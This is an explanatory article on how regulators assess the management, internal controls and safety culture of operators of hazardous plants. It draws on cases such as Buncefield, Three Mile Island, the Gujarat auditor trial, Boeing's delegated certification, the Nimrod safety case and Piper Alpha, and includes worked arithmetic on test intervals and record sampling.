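# How regulators assess the management and internal controls of companies that run hazardous technology

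## What regulators judge when they assess an organisation

Regulators of nuclear power stations, refineries, offshore platforms and aircraft factories examine the companies they oversee as well as the machinery. The company, or operator, runs a hazardous plant, fleet, factory or system and is responsible for its safety. Regulators call an operator that holds a licence a licensee. An organisational assessment covers the operator's procedures, maintenance records, staffing, training and internal checks, and how its people habitually act when safety conflicts with output. The regulator wants to know whether the operator can keep its hazards under control in the years ahead, which a test of the equipment on a single day cannot show.

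Safety equipment deteriorates, mostly out of sight. Sensors drift, seals harden, and later modifications change the conditions a device was designed for. The equipment stays fit for use only while people maintain it, follow sound procedures and report faults to somebody who will act on them.

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was being pumped into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, north of London. According to *Buncefield*, the British regulators' own account, published by the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, the tank had a gauge that staff used to monitor the level and an independent switch that should have stopped the filling automatically. The gauge stuck and the switch did not work, so the tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. The British safety magazine SHP put the total cost at more than £1 billion in its article *Need to maintain operations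 outweighed safety, Buncefield report reveals*. An inspector with an equipment list would have found both devices in place, but the failure lay in how people had looked after them. Brazier's *Buncefield why did it happen* (2011) reproduces the official lessons, including that there had been clear signs of unfit equipment, but nobody had asked why or gone beyond a series of temporary fixes.

According to Brazier's version of the same list of lessons, audits should examine the quality of the management systems and make sure that people use them on the ground and that the systems are effective.

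### Three questions about one valve

A relief valve is a spring-loaded valve on a pressurised vessel. When the pressure rises above a set value, it overcomes the spring and opens the valve, and the contents escape to a flare or another safe place before the vessel bursts. In normal running the valve may stay closed for years, and one that has corroded shut looks the same from the outside as one that would open. Operators therefore remove relief valves at intervals and test them on a bench.

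The assessor reads the test schedule to check whether the arrangement is adequate on paper. The schedule should list every relief valve on the site, including those added in later modifications, and give each valve's set pressure, test interval and the reason for that interval. The procedure should also name the person who may postpone a test and specify what happens to a valve that fails. Gaps matter even when staff are conscientious, because nobody will test a valve that is missing from the list.

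*Do people carry it out?* The assessor picks a few valves and follows each one from the schedule to the workshop certificate and then to the vessel, where the tag number and set pressure should match. A signed form doesn't prove that a test was done, so it helps to ask the fitter to describe the last one. It also helps to ask the planner for the list of overdue tests.

*Does it achieve its purpose?* Suppose a refinery has 40 relief valves and tests every one on schedule, every two years. It has complied perfectly, but 6 of the valves fail to open at the proper pressure on the test bench. That 15 per cent had stopped protecting their vessels at some unknown time in the previous two years. If hidden failures occur at a steady rate λ per year and tests come every T years, the average valve is out of action for roughly λT/2 of the time. Here λ is about 0.075 and T is 2, which gives 7.5 per cent;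 testing every year would roughly halve it. These figures are invented, but an operator that reasons this way can use the condition of its own valves to justify its test interval. However, if the workshop cleans each valve before testing it, all 40 may pass, and the results will not show what condition they were in during service.

Berman and Watson (2017), consultants who review the management of British nuclear sites, argue in *Leadership and Management for Safety* that an operator must be able to justify the interval between refresher courses as well as keep to it. They see little value in a review that only checks compliance. For a permit-to-work system, under which nobody starts a hazardous job without written authorisation, they would check more than the completed permits. They would also ask whether the system helps people make safe decisions and whether those who decide are competent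 to do so. They also follow individual safety decisions through to the outcome. A shortfall may mean that staff ignored a good arrangement or that they faithfully followed a bad one, and these problems need quite different remedies.

### The terms

A *management system* is the set of policies, procedures, roles, records and reviews an operator uses to control its hazards. It includes the valve schedule, the fitter's job description, the certificates and the yearly meeting at which managers look at the failure rate. An *internal control* is a single check inside the organisation that should prevent, detect or correct a failure. Examples are an engineer's approval before anyone postpones a test, a second person's inspection of the refitted valve, and an internal audit of the whole scheme.

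*Safety culture* means the shared values and habits that determine whether people put safety first when it conflicts with output, cost or speed. It determines, for instance, whether a fitter running late at the end of a shutdown does the last three valves properly. *What is safety culture?*, a page from the British rail safety body RSSB, acknowledges that the term has no agreed definition. One of the versions it lists, from the Confederation of British Industry in 1990, is "the way we do things around here".

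An inspection is a regulator's own examination of the operator's site, work and records. An audit is a structured comparison, by insiders or outsiders, of an organisation's practice with stated criteria. The criteria limit what an audit can find. For example, auditors who compare valve testing with the operator's own procedure will find late tests and missing certificates, but they have no grounds for objecting to a two-year interval between tests if the procedure prescribes it.

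### Capability and documents

An operator can have a complete set of documents and still lack the management capability to act on them, which consists of competent people, authority, resources and judgement. If a fitter finds a stuck valve on the last night of a shutdown, for example, somebody competent has to recognise what that means and have the authority to keep the unit shut down while the production manager wants it running. There must be a spare valve and workshop time to fit it. Somebody also has to judge whether other valves in the same service are likely to be stuck, which no procedure can settle in advance.

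*Safety Culture* (1991), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), is the most influential statement of what safety requires of an organisation. It was written by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the IAEA's head. The group called for clear lines of authority and enough experienced staff to do safety work without undue haste or pressure. It wanted large operators to have an independent internal unit that monitors safety and reports to senior management. It said that rewards should not depend on production alone, and that managers could punish gross negligence but should not use punishment in a way that teaches people to hide errors. It considered good practices essential, but not sufficient if staff apply them mechanically.

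Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) groups similar topics under four themes, which Berman and Watson explain as follows. Leadership and governance covers how directors set safety objectives and keep the organisation to them. Decision-making covers how the operator weighs risk, and whether the right people decide at the right time and take uncertainty into account. The capable organisation theme covers whether the operator knows what resources safe operation needs and secures them over time. Learning covers investigation, experience from elsewhere, and the changes that follow.

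An organisation's documents can differ widely from its actual capability, as became clear after a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft was lost in 2006. The aircraft had a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found it "riddled with errors" (quoted in Berman and Watson). The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

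### Where the idea came from

A relief valve also contributed to the accident that did most to make regulators pay attention to management. On 28 March 1979, a valve on the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, opened to relieve pressure and failed to close again. A light in the control room went out when the valve was sent the signal to close, whether or not it closed, so the operators thought the valve was shut. Cooling water drained away, the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

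President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. Its report, later the same year, found fault with hardware but focused more on people and institutions. The operators' training had not prepared them for such an event, their procedures were confusing, and the industry had failed to pass on the lessons of earlier incidents. The commission was equally critical of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had concentrated on equipment and neglected the people who ran it. The GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review by the US Congress's audit office of the various investigations, adds that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had thought most of them unimportant, given its strategy for licensing and design. More inspections of the same kind would therefore not have been enough, because the NRC also needed a reason to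 give weight to what it already knew.

The subject is called "safety culture", a term the IAEA's advisory group first used in 1986, in its report on the international review of that April's explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The group developed the idea further in 1988. By 1991 the term was in wide use, but people interpreted it differently and had no guidance on how to assess it. The group then defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that ensure nuclear safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. It conceded that these qualities are mostly intangible, but proposed that they produce tangible signs, which an assessor can use to assess the qualities.

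Accounts of Chernobyl shifted in the meantime. According to a later analysis, summarised in the consultancy Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, the operators put the reactor into a dangerously unstable condition but did not break vital operating policies, because nobody had articulated any. Nor had anyone told the operating organisation how much depended on the minimum reactivity margin (roughly, a reserve of control rods in the core) or how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power. If that analysis is right, the main fault lay in the instructions, and a check on whether the crew followed them would have missed it.

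The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* says that the 2005 Buncefield incident and Texas City refinery explosion also led the oil industry and its regulators to look critically at leadership, not just at science and engineering. Their concern was process safety, which means preventing major fires, explosions and releases, as distinct from everyday injuries such as falls.

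In *Development of a safety culture model and measure for Great Britain's nuclear industry*, Shaw (2023), an inspector at ONR, takes the investigations of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Davis-Besse and Fukushima as compelling evidence that organisational culture matters. Few in the field would disagree. But investigators look for organisational faults after an accident and find them, and they seldom search as hard at plants where nothing happened. Their reports therefore show that such faults contribute to accidents, but not how common the faults are elsewhere.

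### Judging from indirect signs

Major industrial accidents are "thankfully rare", as Gordon MacDonald, the chairman of the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, wrote in introducing the Buncefield report. The basic difficulty for an assessor is that this rarity makes a plant's accident record a poor guide to its safety. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The first is ten times as dangerous, but its chance of getting through a decade without an accident is 99.0 per cent, against 99.9 per cent for the second, so ten years without an accident give a regulator almost no means of telling them apart. Even a hundred plants of the more dangerous kind would together have a better than one in three chance of an accident-free decade.

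Regulators therefore have to work from things that happen more often. The IAEA group suggested the number and severity of significant events, the number of pending work orders, how long safety systems are out of service, and how thoroughly the plant reviews its own experience. All of these need interpretation. For example, a low count of reported events may come from a well-run plant or from one where people have stopped reporting. The group also expected any operator shown a list of good practices to answer, "But this is what we do already", and it offered its own long list of questions as an aid to self-examination rather than a checklist.

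Because so much was left to judgement, regulators developed different methods. *The Effectiveness of Licensees in Inspecting the Management of Safety*, published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency in 2001, reports that in Budapest in October 1998, members of a nuclear inspection working group compared how they examined licensees' safety management and found "little commonality in approach".

The main steps are recognisable across industries, though they overlap in practice. The regulator first decides who will do the examining, against which criteria and with what access. It may use its own inspectors or a third-party assessor, who belongs to neither the operator nor the regulator. The assessors compare procedures and maintenance records with the work itself. They look at training, staffing and how the operator handles reorganisation. They also test the corrective-action programme, which is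 the operator's system for reporting, ranking, investigating and fixing its own problems. They study safety culture late in the process, through interviews, surveys and observation, because the earlier steps supply much of the evidence for it. Finally, the regulator grades the findings, which are documented failures to meet a requirement or standard, and decides what to do about them. The NRC, for example, uses graded findings and performance indicators to decide how closely to watch each American reactor.

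## Choosing the assessor, the criteria and the access

Before anyone visits a site, the regulator decides who will assess the operator, which criteria the assessor will use, and what the operator must show. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to correct later. An assessor who needs the operator's business next year has a reason to overlook problems, and even an honest one will find little if the operator chooses which records to show.

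The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Improving Nuclear Regulation* (2011), written by senior regulators, describes the regulator's job as overseeing the operator's activities to assure that it runs the plant safely. No regulator can watch everything. The pollution board in the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, oversees about 20,000 plants, so it needs other people to do some of the checking.

### Government inspectors

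The NRC posts resident inspectors, normally at least two, at each operating nuclear power station in the United States. They have offices on the site, sit in on the morning meeting and can walk into the control room unescorted. A resident notices slow changes, such as a growing maintenance backlog or an engineer who no longer speaks up. Visiting inspectors see less of a plant's daily work, but they bring specialist knowledge of subjects such as welding or fire protection and can compare plants.

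Resident inspectors are expensive because each site needs its own, even when nothing is wrong there. A regulator can afford them for a few dozen large power stations but not for thousands of small factories. The NRC recovers most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates, so in a sense the operator pays its own inspector. But the operator can't choose the inspector, negotiate the fee or switch to another regulator.

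An inspector who works beside the same people for years may start to adopt their views, so the NRC limits a resident inspector's stay at one plant, normally to seven years. Visiting inspectors are less likely to grow attached to the staff, but an operator can prepare for their visits. Both kinds of inspector answer to managers who also hear from the industry. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, operators under economic pressure resist safety improvements to existing plants and ask regulators to lighten the regulatory burden.

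### Auditors hired by the plant

A regulator can save money by requiring each plant to hire a private auditor. The auditor may have better technical skills than the regulator's staff, but usually sees the plant only briefly. The plant normally chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently when they wrote *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

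A simple inequality describes the auditor's conflict of interest. Let B be what an auditor gains from a lenient report, mainly repeat business and a useful reputation among other plants. Let p be the chance that somebody exposes the report as false, and L what the auditor then loses, such as a licence and the income from it. The auditor gains by being lenient when B is greater than p × L. A regulator can reduce B by choosing and paying the auditor itself, raise p by rechecking some of the work, and raise L by making the work more valuable to the auditor.

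These measures depend on each other. An auditor whose work nobody checks can take a higher fee and keep auditing as before. If the plant still hires the auditor, a reputation for leniency helps the auditor win business, which weakens the effect of checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the work.

Economists and psychologists disagree about how far incentives can help. Duflo and her colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find impartiality psychologically impossible. If so, a well-meaning auditor could be biased without knowing it, and rewards for accuracy might not help. The argument that reputation alone solves the problem, because a respected auditor's report is worth more, holds only if someone who values the truth is paying attention. In Gujarat, the regulator considered the audits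 too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court had introduced the audits in 1996 because inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, took readings and filed a yearly report. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

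Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would cost roughly 40,000. At these prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

Duflo and colleagues ran a trial with the regulator in 2009 and 2010 at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. If each reading is selected independently, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 11 per cent chance that none of them is repeated.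 In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect them. For particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the limit, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

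Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since 39 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings still lay just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges'. Some of the audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the trial had simply attracted more honest firms. It also counts against the strong form of Bazerman's argument, at least for readings of this kind.

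All the auditors booked their visits in advance, which weakens the comparison because a plant could run its filters harder on the day. This may explain part of the gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges'. But auditors also booked their visits to the plants under the new rules, so this can't easily explain why false reports fell there.

The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. For one common measure of water pollution, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre and the legal limit was only 30, so even a modest fraction of a standard deviation is a lot of pollution. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was in water pollution, with no clear change in air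 pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the difference between the groups was due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and when the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Penalties explain much of this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50 per cent. Accurate audits therefore gave plants little reason to spend money on reducing pollution unless they were among the worst polluters.

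The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised that change. They estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, and called both figures tentative. According to 3ie, a research funder that supported the trial, the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking across its audit scheme in January 2015.

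This is harder to apply to audits of management systems. A second visit to a chimney can come close to its true particulate reading, but two competent assessors may honestly disagree about whether a maintenance department has enough authority. A back-check therefore can't settle which assessor was right or be used to decide a bonus, though it can still establish whether the auditor visited, read the records and spoke to the people named in the report. Randomly reassigning assessors every year may also waste effort where they need months to understand the operator, and Duflo and her colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

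### Employees who act for the regulator

Aircraft certification relies heavily on the manufacturer's own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise a company to approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on its behalf. Boeing has held such an authorisation since 2009, and more than 1,000 of its employees, known as unit members, do this work. The law requires them to be independent of their employer when they act for the FAA.

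Boeing employees who assess the company's work for the FAA know the design, the people and the shortcuts better than any outsider, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough specialists to replace them. Boeing pays their salaries, which saves taxpayers money, but it also decides who is promoted and, in a bad year, who is laid off.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how delegating review to the company can fail. Its new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single sensor's readings. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA did not fully understand the change, having left much of the detailed review to a Boeing unit whose employees acted on the agency's behalf. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee later reported that several of these employees had known about a simulator test in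 which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, with a result he considered catastrophic, but had not told the FAA. A shortage of expertise at the FAA and commercial pressure at Boeing also contributed to the failure.

Congress then required an outside review of how Boeing managed safety and the work the FAA delegated to it. The experts, who included specialists from NASA and the FAA, worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. By then Boeing had moved management of the unit away from the design engineers and business divisions. The panel thought this had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that the company could still retaliate against staff through their salaries and furlough rankings.

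Despite the change in the organisation chart, some engineers in the unit had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The company supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the FAA. Some members said that after they raised concerns, they were reassigned without asking to be or were treated differently by their managers. The panel asked for measurements showing whether Boeing's reforms of the unit were working, but the company supplied none.

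The FAA had added to the pressure. Its staff told the panel that in some cases FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and the unit members, without consulting either. FAA staff also sometimes asked unit members about matters outside their delegated work, such as supplier control, which meant they were reporting on their employer.

The panel found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing had set up a confidential reporting portal in 2019, but employees doubted its anonymity and preferred to report to their managers. The panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded or resolved these reports, and managers might end up investigating reports from within their own chain of command. Product safety made up only about 4 per cent of the executives' annual bonus for 2022.

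The panel based these conclusions mostly on interviews, so they show that retaliation was possible and that some staff feared it, but not how common it was. The FAA accepted the conclusions and agreed with all 53 recommendations in its September 2024 statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*. Of the recommendations, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. In January that year, the cover over an unused door opening had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight.

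### Industry peers

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff on loan from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team observes work, interviews staff and compares the plant with the industry's best practice rather than the legal minimum. INPO then rates the plant and discusses the rating with the company's chief executive.

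A shift manager from another plant can spot a poor handover within minutes. Staff may also speak more freely to a visitor who can't fine their employer. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential to encourage this, although NRC inspectors can read them at the plant. INPO's member companies pay membership fees and lend experienced people whom their own plants also need.

Evaluators have reason to be lenient, because people from the host plant may later evaluate the evaluators' own plants. But they have a strong reason to be strict, since an accident at one company's reactor could close everybody else's. Chief executives see how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

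INPO can't order a plant to shut down, and peer pressure wasn't enough at the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania. INPO's evaluators had criticised the station for years before the NRC closed it in March 1987, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Outsiders also find it hard to judge the system because the ratings are confidential, so they can't compare them with what later happened at the plants. Peer review is therefore a good addition to a regulator with legal powers but probably can't replace one.

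### Detailed rules or a safety case

A prescriptive regulator might require the operator to test every relief valve every two years. A goal-setting regulator would instead require the operator to make the risk of a burst vessel as low as is reasonably practicable, and to explain how. This explanation, called the safety case, should identify the hazards and state what controls each one.

Prescriptive rules are easier to inspect against and treat every operator alike. An inspector with moderate training can tell whether a test is late. But rules come from past experience, so they fit new technology badly, and an operator that has met them all may feel it has nothing more to think about. After the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain moved its offshore industry to safety cases, in which each operator has to work out what could destroy its own platform. The regulator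 then needs people who can challenge that analysis. Most systems mix the two approaches.

Broad goals can be nearly impossible to test. Congress told the FAA to require manufacturers to have a code of ethics stating that safety is the organisation's highest priority. The FAA's expert panel said it might be challenging to regulate how a company puts such a statement into practice. In August 2023, Boeing changed its policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation", and it is hard to see how this would change what an inspector checks.

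Detailed criteria can fail in the opposite way. The panel found that Boeing's safety management procedures reflected the international and FAA frameworks but were so complex and changed so often that many employees did not understand their part in them. Boeing could therefore have passed an audit that only compared its procedures with the frameworks.

New operators pose a separate problem because there is no working plant to inspect. Nuclear regulators from several countries met in Chester in 2017 to compare how they handle this. They defined organisational capability as the resources, processes and infrastructure that an applicant puts in place to conduct its activities safely, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Regulatory Organisations' Oversight of New Licensee Organisational Capability* (2018). A regulator using this definition can examine staffing plans and governance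 before construction starts.

The Nimrod is the standard example of a safety case that failed. Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took four years, according to the consultancy Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. Those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been flying for 30 years.

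Haddon-Cave's inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, as Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* records. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified when it presented the work as finished. He also criticised QinetiQ for supporting the sign-off without checking the work properly. Three organisations took part, including one with the title of independent adviser, but none seriously tried to prove the aircraft unsafe.

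Critics see this as a danger built into the method. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and a long document can hide the gaps. According to Aerossurance, Haddon-Cave found that many of the ministry's other safety cases were too long, among other faults.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod team abused the method by writing the case decades after the design, for an audience that wanted reassurance, and that nobody responsible for flying the aircraft used it to make decisions. The defenders also argue that a checklist would not have saved an aircraft whose owners already believed it was safe, and that a written argument at least commits the operator to reasons an assessor can challenge. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter and involve the people who operate the equipment in writing them. He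 suggested calling them "risk cases". In his speech *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, published by Judiciary UK, he said the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations.

That reply is persuasive about the Nimrod but hard to test in general, because supporters of safety cases can say that any failed one wasn't done properly. The method seems to need a regulator with enough skill and time to look for what the argument leaves out. If the regulator lacks them, simple rules may protect people better.

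### The access an assessor needs

Unannounced visits are the obvious way to prevent an operator from staging what the assessor sees. Two weeks' notice gives an operator time to clear a backlog, brief staff and send away a contractor who might reveal problems. Some work needs an appointment, because senior managers have to schedule interviews and a particular test may happen only once a month. An assessor can book those parts and still arrive unannounced on a Sunday night to watch a shift change.

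Even if interviews are held in private, an operator that chooses the interviewees and arranges the timetable knows or can guess who said what. The Boeing panel held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each, at six company sites or by video, and Boeing handled the logistics. Some employees said company lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Such a briefing may be harmless, but some panel members thought employees treated the exercise as an audit, and the interviewees asked few questions. An assessor should be able to choose interviewees from the staff list, including night-shift workers, contractors and recent leavers, and to offer them protection from retaliation.

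Raw records matter because whoever writes a summary decides what counts. A monthly chart may show 98 per cent of maintenance done on time because a planner moved the late jobs to new dates. The original work orders, with their change history, would show the changed dates. Assessors also need enough people to read what they receive. The Boeing panel obtained more than 4,000 pages, but they came through two company contacts, and confidentiality agreements prevented members from using assistants to go through them. The agreements also kept proprietary information out of the published findings, so outsiders can't check some of the evidence.

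The assessor should choose which records to check. Suppose a plant has 400 maintenance records and 20 of them are false. An assessor who picks 30 at random has about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one false record. If the company picks the 30, the chance may be zero, however carefully the assessor reads them. The assessor also needs some assurance that the list of 400 is complete, and can test this by choosing equipment in the plant and asking for its maintenance records.

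## Checking procedures and maintenance records against the work

Once they have access, assessors compare what the operator has written down with what its staff do. They usually read a procedure, watch someone carry it out, talk to that person and then trace the record back to the part it describes. They need both the documents and the observation because staff may ignore a good procedure, or do a job well but leave no record for the next shift. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Work Planning and Control at the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026), for example, covered both a contractor's safety programmes and their implementation at an oil storage site in Louisiana.

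### Reading the procedure

A competent person should be able to follow the procedure. One way to test this is to ask a qualified fitter who has never done the job to talk through the procedure beside the equipment. The fitter will get stuck on a step such as "make the system safe", which doesn't say how, or on a reference to a document that isn't kept in the workshop.

The procedure also has to cover the job's hazards. To check this, the assessor lists the ways the job could injure somebody or leave the plant unsafe, then looks for the step that prevents each one. Generic paperwork tends to fail this test. BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, investigated an incident involving the cleaning of an oil-treatment vessel on a platform. Its panel concluded that the job safety analysis did not match the cleaning procedures or assess the specific hazards of the job and the equipment.

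The FAA's *Safety Attributes Overview* is more systematic, listing seven qualities of a well-designed process. Responsibility means that an identified person answers for the money and staff the process needs. Authority means that an identified and qualified person can direct the work and change the procedure. Controls are the "checks and restraints" that keep the effects of risks to an acceptable level (FAA, 2021). Interfaces are the interactions between one process and another. Process measurement is a way to monitor results and spot problems early. These five and the procedures themselves make up the FAA's traditional six. The seventh, safety ownership, is a person's understanding of how their role contributes to safety.

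FAA inspectors first assess a process's design, then its performance. They can answer most design questions from documents, but they have to watch the work to assess performance. The table applies the seven attributes to removing and testing a relief valve. The questions are illustrative, not the FAA's own.

| Attribute | Design | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Which manager answers for valve testing and its budget? | Does that manager know how many tests are overdue? |
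| Authority | Who may postpone a test? | Did that person approve the last postponement, or did a planner simply move the date? |
| Procedures | Do the steps give the tools, set pressure and order of work? | Does the fitter use the current version? |
| Controls | What stops anyone starting the equipment while the valve is off? | Is the lock on the switch today? |
| Process measurement | Which figures would reveal that valves are failing between tests? | What did anyone do when those figures last got worse? |
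| Interfaces | How does the workshop tell the control room that a valve is off? | Can the control-room staff name the valves that are off now? |
| Safety ownership | Does the training explain what the valve protects? | Can the fitter say what would happen if it stuck? |

The FAA (2022) acknowledges that no regulation requires these attributes, so an inspector who finds one missing must connect the gap to an actual rule before demanding a change. The guidance comes from the part of the agency that oversees operators such as airlines and repair stations. FAA staff who oversee aircraft factories use a separate list of 15 quality-system elements in the regulations.

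### Watching the job and asking about it

People take more care when an inspector is watching, so work done correctly during an inspection is weak evidence of how it is done at other times. Poor work is much stronger evidence, because a fitter who skips a step in front of an inspector probably regards skipping it as normal.

The assessor should stay for the whole job, including the wait for a signature and the handover to the next shift. A departure from the procedure isn't always the fitter's fault. For example, a gauge may be impossible to read from where the fitter is told to stand. If every fitter departs from the procedure in the same way, it is probably either wrong or impossible to follow in the time allowed.

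Interviews work best beside the equipment and just after the job. Asking what a person does when the procedure can't be followed as written is more useful than asking whether they follow it, which invites a yes. Steve Rae, who worked on the Piper Alpha oil platform, gave an example at a US National Academies workshop. He sometimes went to the control room to get an operator's signature on an electrical isolation permit and found nobody there to help, so he would get some coffee and wait until an operator came back. An inspector who heard this would want to know what people did when they had less time to wait.

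The assessor then traces records in both directions. They check whether the records are true by picking a certificate and inspecting the valve it covers. They check whether the records are complete by picking a valve with fresh tool marks or a new gasket and asking for the paperwork. Auditors find it easier to start from the certificates because the operator can hand them a stack.

### How many records to check

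If 5 per cent of the records in a long register are defective, an assessor who draws 59 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one defective record. The chance that all n records drawn are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the fraction of records that are defective, and 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. For a 95 per cent chance at any defect rate, n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), which is close to 3 ÷ p when p is small.

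| Share of records defective | Random sample needed for a 95% chance of meeting at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A short register needs slightly fewer. If it holds 200 records and 10 are defective, 51 are enough.

These figures are correct only if the assessor recognises every defective record in the sample. If 5 per cent of the records in the register are defective and the assessor spots only 70 per cent of those, the detectable share falls to 3.5 per cent, and the sample has to grow from 59 records to 85.

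A sample of 59 records with no defects does not establish that the register is free of faults. If 1 per cent of the register were defective, a sample of that size would still come back clean more than half the time. One defect in 59 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, so a single bad record does not establish how common the problem is.

The arithmetic is valid only if every record has the same chance of selection, so it does not apply if the operator picks the files. An assessor can also bias the sample, for example by taking all the files from one quiet week or only from the day shift.

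A register with missing entries causes more trouble, because it can mislead even an assessor who samples at random. If 50 of 1,000 jobs went wrong and nobody recorded 40 of those 50, the register lists 960 jobs, of which only 10, about 1 per cent, are bad. A random sample of 59 then has a better than even chance of containing no bad jobs, and even checking all 960 would miss the 40 unrecorded ones. The assessor therefore needs a second list that people kept for another purpose, such as spare parts issued from the store, tool loans or time cards, and should ask for the maintenance record that matches each entry.

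Inspectors often prefer to look where they expect trouble, such as night work by contractors. They find more faults per hour that way, but they can't use the result to estimate the state of the whole register. An inspector with limited time might reasonably check a random sample first, then spend the remaining hours where they suspect faults. Neither method is enough for a failure that must almost never happen. Few inspectors can read 2,995 records, so they also have to ask how the process could let such a failure through.

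### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha had a permit-to-work system for hazardous jobs. An operations representative was supposed to inspect the site before suspending or closing a permit, and the supervisor of the tradesmen doing the job was supposed to return the permit in person. The official inquiry report by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen described the procedure as "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded". The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a condensed version of that report, states that people commonly left out signatures and gas-test results. Operations staff often suspended or closed permits without inspecting the site, and supervisors often left permits on the control-room desk at the end of a shift.

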